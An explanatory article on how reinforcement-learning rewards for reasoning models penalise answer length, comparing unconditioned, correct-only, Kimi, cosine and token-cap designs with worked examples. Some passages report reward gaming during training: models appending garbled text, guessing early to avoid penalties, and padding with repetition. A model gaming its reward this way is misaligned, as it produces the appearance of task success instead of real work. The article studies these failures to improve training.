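# Length and efficiency penalties that depend on correctness in the training of reasoning models

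## How reasoning models are trained and why their answers get longer

A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek's R1, is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. Developers train these models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. Answers tend to get longer during this training, so they cost more to produce and take longer to arrive. To hold the cost down, developers often add a length penalty, which lowers the reward for longer answers. If the penalty applies to every answer, a model can raise its reward by guessing early on questions it would probably fail anyway. Many developers therefore make the penalty depend on whether the answer is correct.

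### Questions, rollouts and marks

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Each token takes roughly one more pass through the network, so the number of tokens in an answer is a fair measure of the computation it requires. The chain of thought is the working that the model writes before its final answer. On a hard contest problem, it can run to thousands of tokens and include false starts, checks and second attempts.

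*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a minimal version of the training loop. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from a network that had only learned to continue text, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. For each question, the model generated a group of 16 complete responses, called rollouts. A verifier then marked each final answer. In mathematics, the verifier can be a simple program that compares the model's answer with the known one, and in coding it can run the submitted program against test cases. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right tags, but no part of the reward judged the reasoning itself. Over 10,400 updates, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

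Because the verifier checks only the final answer, a response that reaches the right number through broken reasoning gets full reward. To reduce this problem, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), which describes another reasoning model, excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from the training set. Its developers also asked a model to guess each remaining answer without a chain of thought, and removed the questions it got right within eight tries. For questions with free-form answers, they trained a separate model to judge whether an answer matched the reference. Whether the verifier is a program or a model, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

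### Comparing the answers in a group

For each rollout the training algorithm computes an advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than a baseline. The usual baseline is the average reward of the group:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}, \qquad \bar{r} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. The update makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction has a stronger effect. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage because the verifier scores the response as a whole, so a useless digression in a correct answer is reinforced as strongly as the step that solved the problem.

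Algorithms differ in what they do next. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a cheaper replacement for an older method that needs a second large network to estimate the baseline. GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, a step known as group normalisation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

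Other algorithms skip the division. The leave-one-out method, which *Back to Basics* (2024) recommended for language models, compares each rollout with the average of the others:

$$A_i^{\text{LOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Leaving a rollout out of its own baseline makes the baseline independent of the response being evaluated, which keeps the estimate of the update unbiased, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) gives the same formula for training on chains of thought. The leave-one-out advantage equals the plain advantage (reward minus group average, which Kimi k1.5 uses) multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, so for a group of 16 the two differ by about 7% and rank the rollouts identically. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more for length penalties, because it can magnify a very small penalty.

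When two of four rollouts are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The table gives the advantages under each rule for this group and for a harder question on which only one of four rollouts succeeded.

| Group | Rollout | Reward | Reward minus average | Leave-one-out | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of four correct | correct | 1 | +0.50 | +0.67 | +1.00 |
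| | wrong | 0 | −0.50 | −0.67 | −1.00 |
| One of four correct | correct | 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| | wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.58 |

(Some implementations compute the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$, which turns the 1.00 in the first group into 0.87.)

When all four rollouts are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes almost nothing to the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that this holds however many of the rollouts were wrong. Such groups are common, and both very easy and very hard questions produce them.

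### Why length grows when nobody asks for it

If one of the two correct rollouts in the first group took 50 tokens and the other 2,000, the table would not change. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the same two lengths in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* to argue that an outcome-only reward contains no signal in favour of concise reasoning. Such a reward contains no direct signal in favour of long reasoning either, yet length usually increases during training.

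Answers get longer partly because longer reasoning helps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer as its accuracy rose, and the added text included checks of earlier steps and alternative approaches. On a hard question, a rollout in which the model catches its own mistake is longer and more likely to be right than one in which it does not. Long rollouts then get most of the positive advantages, and the model learns to write more.

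That does not explain why answers to easy questions also get longer. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected questions that their model already solved in every rollout at the start of training. The advantages on these questions are zero, so they should not affect length, yet the answers got longer on both training and held-out questions. The researchers also counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new stretch of reasoning. These became more frequent on hard and easy questions alike, though more so on hard ones. They conclude that habits useful on hard problems carry over to easy ones because a single network handles both. The word counts are only a correlation, but the explanation fits another of their results, that the same lengthening appeared when they trained the model by imitation, with no reward.

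*Ring-Zero* (2026), which covers training runs on models of up to a trillion parameters, calls the same drift "length inertia". Answers to simple questions that the model got right on its first rollout kept growing during training. When the developers doubled the maximum length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, responses nearly doubled in length too, for little extra reward. In one ablation, the reward ignored length and the rule for the format of a response was loose. The model learned to append endless garbled text after its answer, so length rose sharply while the reward stayed flat. This stopped once the developers gave credit only to responses that ended properly after the answer.

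Details of the algorithm also contribute, though the evidence on this conflicts. The original GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each response. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token carries a penalty of 0.01 when the answer is 100 tokens long and 0.0001 when it is 10,000 tokens long. As *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains, the averaging favours short answers among correct ones and long answers among wrong ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also argues that a bias in GRPO may make wrong answers progressively longer, and proposes a corrected version, Dr. GRPO. According to the overview in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), Dr. GRPO removes both the averaging over length and the division by the standard deviation, but its updates are noisier.

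The Ring-Zero developers compared the same two ways of weighting tokens and got the opposite result. Equal weight for every token made length grow strongly, while averaging within each response kept it flat. Both findings could be right, because equal weighting gives a long response more influence on the update in either direction. It should therefore lengthen answers when the long rollouts are mostly correct and shorten them when they are mostly wrong. Neither group reports testing this directly, and it is too early to treat either weighting as a fix for verbosity.

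Responses also don't always get longer during training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response length of two mid-sized models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, fell during training on coding questions. One suggested explanation is that a response is penalized if it contains no code, and shorter responses are more likely to finish within the token limit. The experimenters did not measure how often responses reached the limit, so this explanation is a guess.

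### Overthinking and what it costs

Researchers call the unneeded part of all this text overthinking. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines it as extra thought tokens that don't improve performance. The survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes a full chain of thought for "What is 2 + 3?", and also describes models that repeatedly recheck their own intermediate results. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports outputs on trivial problems that are tens or even hundreds of times longer than those of ordinary models, with marginal benefit. Accuracy often falls once the output passes a certain length.

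The Kimi developers use "overthinking" more loosely, for the growth in length during training, which improved performance but which they judged too expensive. The distinction matters when designing a penalty, because removing tokens that contribute a little saves money but loses some accuracy, while removing tokens that contribute nothing loses none.

The final Ring-Zero model has three settings for reasoning effort, and its results show that longer answers can improve accuracy a lot or very little. On the 2026 AIME, moving from the lowest setting to the middle one raised the average length from 2,353 tokens to 8,085 and accuracy from 68.8% to 90.8%. The highest setting used 20,817 tokens on average and added 0.6 points. On a harder contest set, the February 2026 Harvard-MIT tournament, moving from the middle setting to the highest added 4.3 points, so the length at which extra tokens become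 wasteful depends on the question.

Results from Wu and colleagues suggest that much of a reasoning model's text is unnecessary. They started from a small model (1.5 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1) that averaged 15,498 tokens per problem on the 2024 AIME and solved 30.0% of the problems. They then trained it with a cap of about 8,000 tokens and cut off unusually long responses, but only in groups where every rollout was correct. The trained model solved 52.2% of the problems with an average of 5,151 tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for some of that improvement. DeepScaleR-Preview, which other researchers had earlier trained from the same starting model, solved 40.3% with an average of 9,430 tokens. Wu and colleagues' model solved more problems than DeepScaleR-Preview with about 45% fewer tokens.

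Overthinking raises users' bills. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, say that it wastes computing resources, lengthens response times and worsens the user experience, and they regard it as an obstacle to using reasoning models in real products. DeepSeek conceded that R1 still reasons excessively on simpler questions.

Longer answers also make training use more compute, because the model has to generate every rollout before the verifier can check it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated 512 rollouts per update, each limited to 32,768 tokens, for a maximum of about 17 million tokens per update. DeepSeek doubled the limit late in the run. Most rollouts presumably stopped well short of the limit, but any growth in average length increases the compute needed for each remaining update.

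### Which answers should carry the penalty

A developer who wants shorter answers can subtract from the reward for each token or add a bonus for brevity, but must decide which rollouts this applies to. An unconditioned penalty, the simplest choice, applies to all of them. It gives a short wrong answer a higher reward than a long wrong one, which encourages the model to stop early on questions it finds hard. A correct-only penalty applies only to right answers, which removes that incentive but puts no pressure on a failing rollout to end. An asymmetric penalty, such as the one the Kimi developers adopted, applies to both right and wrong answers but treats them differently. Lee and colleagues call the handling of wrong rollouts a critical and often under-explored choice in the design of these rewards. Because the length term enters the same group comparison as correctness, this choice can change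 which answers the model learns to prefer as well as how many tokens it uses.

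## Four length rewards scored on the same answers

Each choice about which answers to penalize for length corresponds to a short formula, and the formulas are easiest to compare on the same answers. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question, with a limit of 10,000 tokens per attempt. Two attempts are correct, at 2,000 and 6,000 tokens, and two are wrong, at 1,000 and 9,000 tokens. A reward based only on the final answer gives them 1, 1, 0 and 0. Let $y_i$ be this reward for attempt $i$, $L_i$ the attempt's length in tokens and $L_{\max}$ the limit.

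### A penalty on every answer

The unconditioned penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token from every rollout:

$$r_i = y_i - 0.3\,\frac{L_i}{L_{\max}}$$

The coefficient of 0.3, an arbitrary choice for this example, means an answer using the full 10,000 tokens loses 0.3. The correct answers lose 0.06 and 0.18, so they score 0.94 and 0.82. The wrong answers start from zero and score −0.03 and −0.27. As long as the coefficient is below 1, every correct answer scores above every wrong one, whatever their lengths.

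*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) uses a length term of this form but replaces 0.3 with an adjustable strength. It pairs different penalties with different phrases in the prompt, so a user can later ask for a long or a short response.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sets the coefficient to 1 and makes its sign depend on the question. If shorter responses to a question are more accurate than longer ones, the reward subtracts $L_i/L_{\max}$. If longer responses are more accurate, it adds the same amount, and if accuracy doesn't differ, it has no length term. Within a question, the term still applies to both right and wrong answers. The paper calls length a secondary signal, but with a coefficient of 1, length can cancel most of the reward for being correct. On a question that favours short responses, a correct answer of 9,000 tokens would score 0.1 and a wrong answer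 of 1,000 tokens would score −0.1.

### A penalty on correct answers only

The best-known correct-only penalty comes from Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*. Their reward is

$$r_i = y_i\left[1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_i-\mu}{s}\right)\right], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct rollouts for the same question. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$, with $0 \le \alpha < 1$, sets the strength of the penalty. Arora and Zanette tried 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Because $y_i$ multiplies everything else, a wrong answer scores zero at any length. A correct answer loses at most $\alpha$, so it always scores higher than a wrong one.

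In the example, the correct answers have lengths of 2,000 and 6,000, with a mean of 4,000 and a standard deviation of 2,000. Their normalised lengths are therefore −1 and +1, which the sigmoid maps to 0.27 and 0.73. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the two answers score 0.95 and 0.85.

Arora and Zanette normalise length within each question because hard problems need longer answers, and a fixed penalty per token would penalise those answers most. As a result, the reward no longer reflects how many tokens an answer saves. If the two correct answers had taken 2,000 and 2,010 tokens, their normalised lengths would still be −1 and +1 and their scores would still be 0.95 and 0.85. The unconditioned penalty would separate them by 0.0003. The formula also fails when only one rollout is correct, because the standard deviation is then zero, so an implementation needs a separate rule.

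### The Kimi k1.5 length reward

The length reward in *Kimi k1.5*, published in January 2025, a few weeks before Arora and Zanette's, also measures each rollout against its group. It uses the shortest and longest rollouts, whether right or wrong:

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{L_i - L_{\text{shortest}}}{L_{\text{longest}} - L_{\text{shortest}}}$$

$$\text{length term}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda_i & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \min(0, \lambda_i) & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

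$\lambda_i$ runs from +0.5 for the shortest rollout to −0.5 for the longest and crosses zero halfway between the two lengths. If all rollouts have the same length, the length term is zero for all. The developers multiply the term by a weight and add it to the ordinary correctness reward. Arora and Zanette wrote that the Kimi procedure did not appear to have a parameter for trading accuracy against length, but this weight seems to be one.

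In the example, the shortest rollout has 1,000 tokens and the longest 9,000, so the midpoint is 5,000. The correct answers get 0.375 and −0.125. For the wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, $\lambda_i$ is +0.5, but taking the minimum with zero gives 0. The wrong answer of 9,000 tokens gets the full −0.5.

Both ends of this scale come from wrong answers, so wrong answers affect the rewards for correct ones. Without the wrong 9,000-token answer, the longest would be the correct one at 6,000 tokens, and its length term would drop from −0.125 to −0.5.

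### The cosine reward

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, wanted to control the growth of reasoning during training, which included letting it grow where more thought might help. They asked for three things from a reward. Correct answers should score above wrong ones, short correct answers above long correct ones, and long wrong answers above short wrong ones. Their reason for the last rule is that a model should think for longer when it is less likely to be right. The curve they chose is

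$$r(L) = r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\left[1 + \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)\right]$$

where $r_0$ is the reward at length zero and $r_L$ the reward at the limit. Correct and wrong answers each have their own pair of end values. The curve is nearly flat close to either end and steepest in the middle.

The order of the arguments in the paper's main formula would swap the two ends of the reward curve if implemented literally with the function in the appendix. The definitions of the end values make the intended direction clear. *AAPO* (2025), which reuses the reward, writes out separate curves for correct and wrong answers, and both run in that direction.

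In one set of runs, Yeo and colleagues lowered the reward for a correct answer from 2 to 1 as length increased, and raised the reward for a wrong answer from −10 to 0. The four example answers would score 1.90, 1.35, −9.76 and −0.24, so length changes the reward far more for wrong answers than for correct ones. Quick answers are also risky, because near length zero a model must be right more than five times in six for its average reward to be positive. Yeo and colleagues describe the effect of the ratio between the two rewards as a kind of trained risk aversion.

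The tables below use illustrative end values to keep the cosine reward on the same scale as the others. The cosine reward falls from 1 to 0.5 for correct answers and rises from −0.5 to 0 for wrong ones.

### The mixed group

The next table uses $\alpha = 0.2$ for the correct-only penalty. It shows the Kimi length term before weighting, then the total reward with an illustrative weight of 0.2.

| Rollout | Unconditioned | Correct-only | Kimi length term | Kimi total | Cosine |
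|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.375 | 1.075 | 0.95 |
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.125 | 0.975 | 0.67 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.49 |
| Wrong, 9,000 tokens | −0.27 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.10 | −0.01 |

All four rewards score the shorter correct answer above the longer one, and both correct answers above both wrong ones. They differ in how they score the wrong answers. The short wrong answer scores 0.24 higher than the long one under the unconditioned penalty and 0.10 higher under the Kimi reward. The correct-only penalty scores the two equally, and the cosine reward scores the long one 0.48 higher.

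In a group like this the disagreement has a limited effect, because the reward gap between right and wrong answers is much larger than the gap between two wrong ones. An algorithm that subtracts the group average pushes the model away from both wrong answers, whichever length reward it uses. This no longer holds when the group contains no correct answer.

### A group with only wrong answers

Suppose the model fails a harder question four times, at 1,000, 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 tokens. A plain correctness reward gives all four rollouts the same score, so their advantages over the group average are zero, but a length term can make them nonzero. The table gives each rollout's advantage, with the same settings as before.

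| Wrong answer | Unconditioned | Correct-only | Kimi, weight 0.2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | +0.11 | 0 | +0.03 | −0.22 |
| 3,000 tokens | +0.05 | 0 | +0.03 | −0.13 |
| 6,000 tokens | −0.04 | 0 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| 9,000 tokens | −0.13 | 0 | −0.07 | +0.26 |

Under the unconditioned penalty, training now makes the shortest failure more likely and the longest less likely. The cosine reward does the opposite, whether or not the extra text brought the model any closer to an answer. Under the correct-only penalty, the group still contributes nothing.

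The Kimi reward falls between the unconditioned and correct-only penalties. It pushes the model away from the 9,000-token failure and gives the failures at 1,000 and 3,000 tokens the same small positive advantage. Neither received a bonus, and their advantages are positive only because the penalties on the longer failures lowered the group average below zero.

### What the Kimi formula does to wrong answers

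The Kimi reward also penalizes long wrong answers, though it is easily mistaken for a correct-only penalty because short wrong answers earn no bonus. The second line of the formula, $\min(0, \lambda_i)$, is negative for every wrong answer longer than the midpoint of the group. Just after the formula, *Kimi k1.5* describes the reward as "explicitly penalizing long responses with incorrect answers".

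Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the opposite description in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*. They write that the Kimi reward "encourages all responses to be shorter", and contrast it with Arora and Zanette's, which shortens only correct ones. Beside this description they print the same formula, including the minimum. Their description fits the formula for wrong answers longer than the midpoint, but not for those below it, where shortening a wrong answer earns nothing. In the first example group, wrong answers of 4,000 and 1,000 tokens would both have a length term of zero.

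The label "asymmetric" is therefore accurate. Long failures lose reward, short failures neither gain nor lose, and correct answers can do either. Liu and colleagues warn in their description that a model could exploit the reward by favouring short responses, and this warning still has some merit because the midpoint is relative to the group. If the model's failures on hard questions get shorter, the longest failure in each group does too, and the midpoint falls. The longest rollout in a group always receives the full −0.5 if it is wrong. The pressure to shorten failures therefore continues at every length, although it is weaker than under an unconditioned penalty because it disappears for the shorter part of each group.

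*ERR+* (2026) copies the asymmetry and explains that it stops short wrong answers from getting a length bonus. It measures length from the group's average, so the penalty on a wrong answer begins at the average length instead of the midpoint. It also passes the normalised length through a function that keeps the result between −1 and 1, because one rollout that runs to the token limit can stretch a linear scale until the differences between the others nearly vanish. The Kimi scale has this weakness. If three rollouts take 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 tokens and a fourth takes 10,000, the three short ones get $\lambda$ values of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46.

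### Token caps

The simplest way to discourage long answers leaves the reward formula alone and lowers the limit. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, cut off each response after a set number of tokens during training and then run the ordinary verifier on what remains:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the first } L_{\text{cap}} \text{ tokens contain a correct final answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

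An answer cut off at the token cap gives the verifier nothing to check, so it scores zero even if the model was about to get it right. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, the four answers in the first example score 1, 0, 0 and 0. *DLER* (2025) calls this rule the simple truncation penalty.

A cap depends on correctness only crudely. Correct answers below the cap earn the same reward whether they take 500 tokens or 3,900. Wrong answers score zero at every length, as under the correct-only penalty. Unlike that penalty, the cap gives a model that is running out of tokens a reason to guess, because a guess might be right and the model has no chance if it keeps reasoning.

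Hou and colleagues state the token limit in the model's prompt. They also lower the cap in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000, since a cap far below the model's usual length would leave few answers to reward. Starting from the same small model that Wu and colleagues used, staged training cut the average response across four mathematics benchmarks from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, while average accuracy rose from 56.8% to 57.4%. For QwQ-32B, a larger model already trained with reinforcement learning, length fell from 8,763 tokens to 4,494 and accuracy from 85.6% to 82.4%. The trained models still exceed the cap when their answers aren't cut off. After a single round of training at 2,000 tokens, the small model averaged 7,574 tokens on the 2024 AIME.

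Liu and colleagues trained the same small model with a cap of 4,096 tokens and got a much worse result. Average accuracy on the same four benchmarks fell from 56.9% to 49.4%, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 28.9% to 19.2%. Hou and colleagues' single round at 4,000 tokens had barely changed AIME accuracy, which was 29.4% before and 29.0% after. However, Liu and colleagues' model ended up with much shorter answers, averaging 1,646 tokens compared with 5,232 for Hou and colleagues' model.

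Part of the difference probably comes from when each group stopped training. Hou and colleagues kept only checkpoints (saved versions of the model) whose accuracy on the 2022 and 2023 AIME had dropped by no more than a tenth, and chose the one with the shortest answers. That rule would tend to reject a model that had shortened its reasoning too much. The training questions and the number of rollouts per question also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the stopping rule contributed.

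Length caps reduce accuracy most on hard questions, which need longer responses. Liu and colleagues found that even a cap of 8,192 tokens cut off more than 45% of responses at the start of training, and still more than 10% after 200 steps. Over 75% of responses to the AIME questions ran past 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems. The cap lowered AIME accuracy by 4.1 points and average accuracy across the four benchmarks by 1.6 points.

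They object that a cap gives a long correct answer the same score as a wrong one. Their alternative keeps a generous limit of 16,384 tokens and adds a bonus of 0.5 to any correct answer shorter than a much lower target. In the first example, with a target of 4,000 tokens, the correct answers would score 1.5 and 1 instead of 1 and 0.

Other designs penalize an overlong answer more than a wrong one. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives −1 to any response that exceeds the limit and 0 to a wrong answer within it, after early tests in which about 10% of responses became repetitive and abnormally long. The cosine reward can also drop sharply at the limit. In the runs where a wrong answer could score between −10 and 0, Yeo and colleagues also gave −10 for reaching the limit, so a wrong answer that ended just short of it scored almost 0, while one that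 reached it scored the same as an instant wrong guess.

Every training run caps response length, even when the reward has no length term. Yeo and colleagues trained two models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no length term, inside a window of about 16,000 tokens. Responses grew until many no longer fitted in the window, which lowered training accuracy. The share of responses that overran the window levelled off before 100%, which the researchers take as a sign that the window had started to push length down.

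## Why an unconditioned penalty teaches early guessing, and what conditioning changes

The length rewards in the previous section scored finished answers. A model that is still working on a question has only some chance of being right, and a length penalty changes how long it is worth continuing. Let $p(L)$ be the chance that the model is right if it stops and answers after $L$ tokens, and let $\lambda$ be the penalty per token. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 before the length term, and we assume for now that the model has to answer. The reward favours the stopping point with the highest expected score. Training may never bring the model to that point, but the calculation shows which direction training pushes it.

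### Two stopping rules

Under an unconditioned penalty the expected reward is $p(L) - \lambda L$. Another token adds $p'(L)$, the rate at which the chance of success is rising, and always costs $\lambda$. The best place to stop is where

$$p'(L) = \lambda$$

*OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri et al., 2026) uses this reward to train a small add-on that cuts off the chain of thought of a reasoning model whose weights stay fixed or barely change. The paper interprets $\lambda$ as the gain in confidence that justifies generating one more token.

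Under a correct-only penalty the model pays for its tokens only if it turns out to be right, so the expected reward is $p(L)(1-\lambda L)$. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, write out the underlying reward, which is 1 minus a fixed price per token for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The stopping rule below comes from applying elementary calculus to that reward, not from a published derivation. Setting the derivative to zero gives

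$$p'(L)\,(1-\lambda L) = \lambda\, p(L), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{p'(L)}{p(L)} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda L}$$

The left side of the first equation is the gain in the chance of success, multiplied by the reward a correct answer would still earn. The right side is the penalty per token, multiplied by the chance that it applies. For a model with a 5% chance of success, the expected penalty is therefore a twentieth of the full penalty. If the full penalty is 0.03 per 1,000 tokens, the first 1,000 tokens must raise this model's chance of success by 3 percentage points to be worthwhile under the unconditioned penalty, but only by about 0.15 points under the correct-only penalty. When success is nearly certain, the two rules are almost the same.

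Two published rules come close to the correct-only one. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, train a controller that reads an agent's reasoning in chunks and decides when to act. Stopping after $t$ chunks gives a reward of $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, if the action matches the one the agent would choose after its full reasoning, and zero otherwise. They prove that stopping later is worthwhile only if the logarithm of the match probability $p$ rises by at least $-\log\gamma$ per chunk. In continuous form, $p'/p$ must exceed a constant, whereas under a per-token penalty on correct answers the required rate rises as the answer gets longer. On a simulated shopping task, one setting of the controller used 42% fewer reasoning tokens than full reasoning, and the success rate fell from 43.0% to 42.8%.

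Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, train the reasoning model itself with a discount on the reward for correctness. For a discount close to 1, they show that the expected reward is approximately $p\,(1-\varepsilon(L-1))$, where $\varepsilon = 1-\gamma$ and $L$ is now the average length of the successful attempts. This is nearly the correct-only formula. They remark that a small negative reward per step is equivalent to discounting in this setting. The equivalence holds approximately if every attempt succeeds. If many attempts fail, a negative reward per step penalizes the failures too, while the discount doesn't. This is the whole difference between the two stopping rules above.

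Both rules compare one token with the next, which is enough if the chance of success rises quickly at first and then levels off. But on a hard problem, that chance may stay flat for thousands of tokens until the model finds the key step, so the rule has to consider more than the next token. Ehab and colleagues' rule stops only when the current chance of being right is at least as high as the expected value of continuing and stopping at the best later moment, after subtracting the penalty for the extra tokens. They prove that stopping at a fixed level of confidence can be worse than this by an arbitrarily large factor, even if the threshold is the best possible and the chance of success is known exactly. Two half-finished solutions may have the same current chance of being right, while only one has a promising line left to follow.

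### A hard question and a four-option question

The penalty of 0.03 per 1,000 tokens comes from the previous section's example. It is within the range Ehab and colleagues tried, 0.001 to 0.2 per 1,000 tokens, not counting their runs with no penalty.

The table gives the expected reward for answering at once and for reasoning for 10,000 tokens on two hypothetical questions. The first is a hard question that the model gets right 5% of the time if it answers at once and 30% of the time after reasoning. The second has four options, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time, and reasoning raises that to only 35%. The last column keeps the correct-only penalty but scores a wrong answer −1.

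| Question | Choice | Chance of being right | Unconditioned | Correct-only | Correct-only, −1 if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | answer at once | 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| | think first | 30% | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.49 |
| Four options | answer at once | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| | think first | 35% | 0.05 | 0.245 | −0.405 |

On the hard question, the unconditioned penalty makes an immediate guess the better choice, even though thinking would make the model six times as likely to be right. The penalty for using 10,000 tokens is 0.30 whether or not the answer is correct, and those tokens raise the chance of success by only 25 percentage points. Under the correct-only penalty, the expected penalty for the same tokens is 0.09 (30% of 0.30), so thinking is clearly the better choice.

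*RecGPT-Mobile-V2* (2026), a technical report on a model that generates search queries, describes this kind of guessing in practice and explains why a length penalty on every response failed. A response may be short because the user's intent is obvious, or because the model guessed a popular query without using the input, and the penalty rewards both equally. Under continued pressure, the model dropped its reasoning phase faster than it could learn to keep its queries tied to the input. Rewarding responses for coming close to a target length can instead lead the model to fill the remaining tokens with repetition. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) similarly attributes the weakness of rewarding brevity in every answer to the fact that short wrong answers and long correct ones earn similar rewards.

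Lee and colleagues call it an open question why correct-only rewards resist collapse, a training failure in which length and accuracy both fall sharply. The stopping rules suggest part of an answer. Under an unconditioned penalty, the model gains most by giving up on questions it will probably fail, because it loses little chance of success and still avoids the full penalty. If training then makes the model worse at reasoning, it gains by giving up on more questions. Under a correct-only penalty, the expected penalty falls along with the chance of success, which weakens this feedback loop.

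### Where guessing still pays

On the four-option question, guessing also wins under the correct-only penalty, with an expected reward of 0.25 against 0.245 for reasoning. Reasoning is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success to at least 35.7%, since $0.25/0.7 \approx 0.357$, and here it reaches only 35%. The expected penalty is low for a model that will probably fail, but a blind guess already has a 25% chance, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning must multiply that chance by at least 1.43. On the hard question, reasoning multiplies the chance of success by 6.

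The two choices in this example have similar expected rewards, so small changes in the assumptions can change which is better. The example assumes that the chance of a correct answer rises only at the end of the reasoning. If it rose steadily from 25% to 35%, the best choice would be to stop after about 4,200 tokens, for an expected reward of 0.255. Replacing the token penalty with a discount of 3% per 1,000 tokens would also favour thinking, with an expected reward of 0.258 against 0.25 for guessing.

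The choice also depends on the size of the penalty. On the hard question, thinking beats guessing as long as the penalty per 1,000 tokens is below 0.025 when it is unconditioned, or below 0.083 when it applies only to correct answers. On the four-option question, the limits are 0.010 and 0.029. Conditioning on correctness therefore roughly triples the penalty a developer can set before guessing becomes the better choice, but a high enough penalty will still produce guesses. Guessing becomes the better choice at lower penalties on questions that are easy to guess, which is one reason some developers remove them from the training data.

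A fixed penalty per token also causes a problem for long answers. At 0.03 per 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 33,333 tokens scores zero, the same as a wrong one, and anything longer scores below zero. A model would then score higher by failing such a question quickly than by solving it at length. DeepSeek allowed answers about twice as long as 33,333 tokens late in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Peng and colleagues argue more mildly that a fixed penalty can dominate the reward for long correct answers to hard questions and so suppress reasoning the model needs, while a penalty low enough for hard questions does little to shorten easy ones. They also measured lower accuracy when they trained with a linear penalty.

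Under Arora and Zanette's reward, a correct answer can lose at most $\alpha$, so scores are never negative. This limit also means that thinking earns a higher expected reward than guessing whenever it multiplies the chance of a correct answer by more than $1/(1-\alpha)$, however many tokens it takes. When $\alpha = 0.2$, that threshold is 1.25. On the four-option question, thinking multiplies the chance by 1.4, so it would earn more than guessing.

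The correct-only penalty has a drawback when the model is unlikely to solve the problem. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of success and further reasoning won't improve it. Writing 10,000 more tokens lowers the expected reward by 0.30 under the unconditioned penalty, but by only 0.003 under the correct-only one. The reward still favours stopping, but the difference may be too small to have much effect on training, so the model can keep using tokens on questions it has almost no chance of solving.

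### A score of −1 for wrong answers

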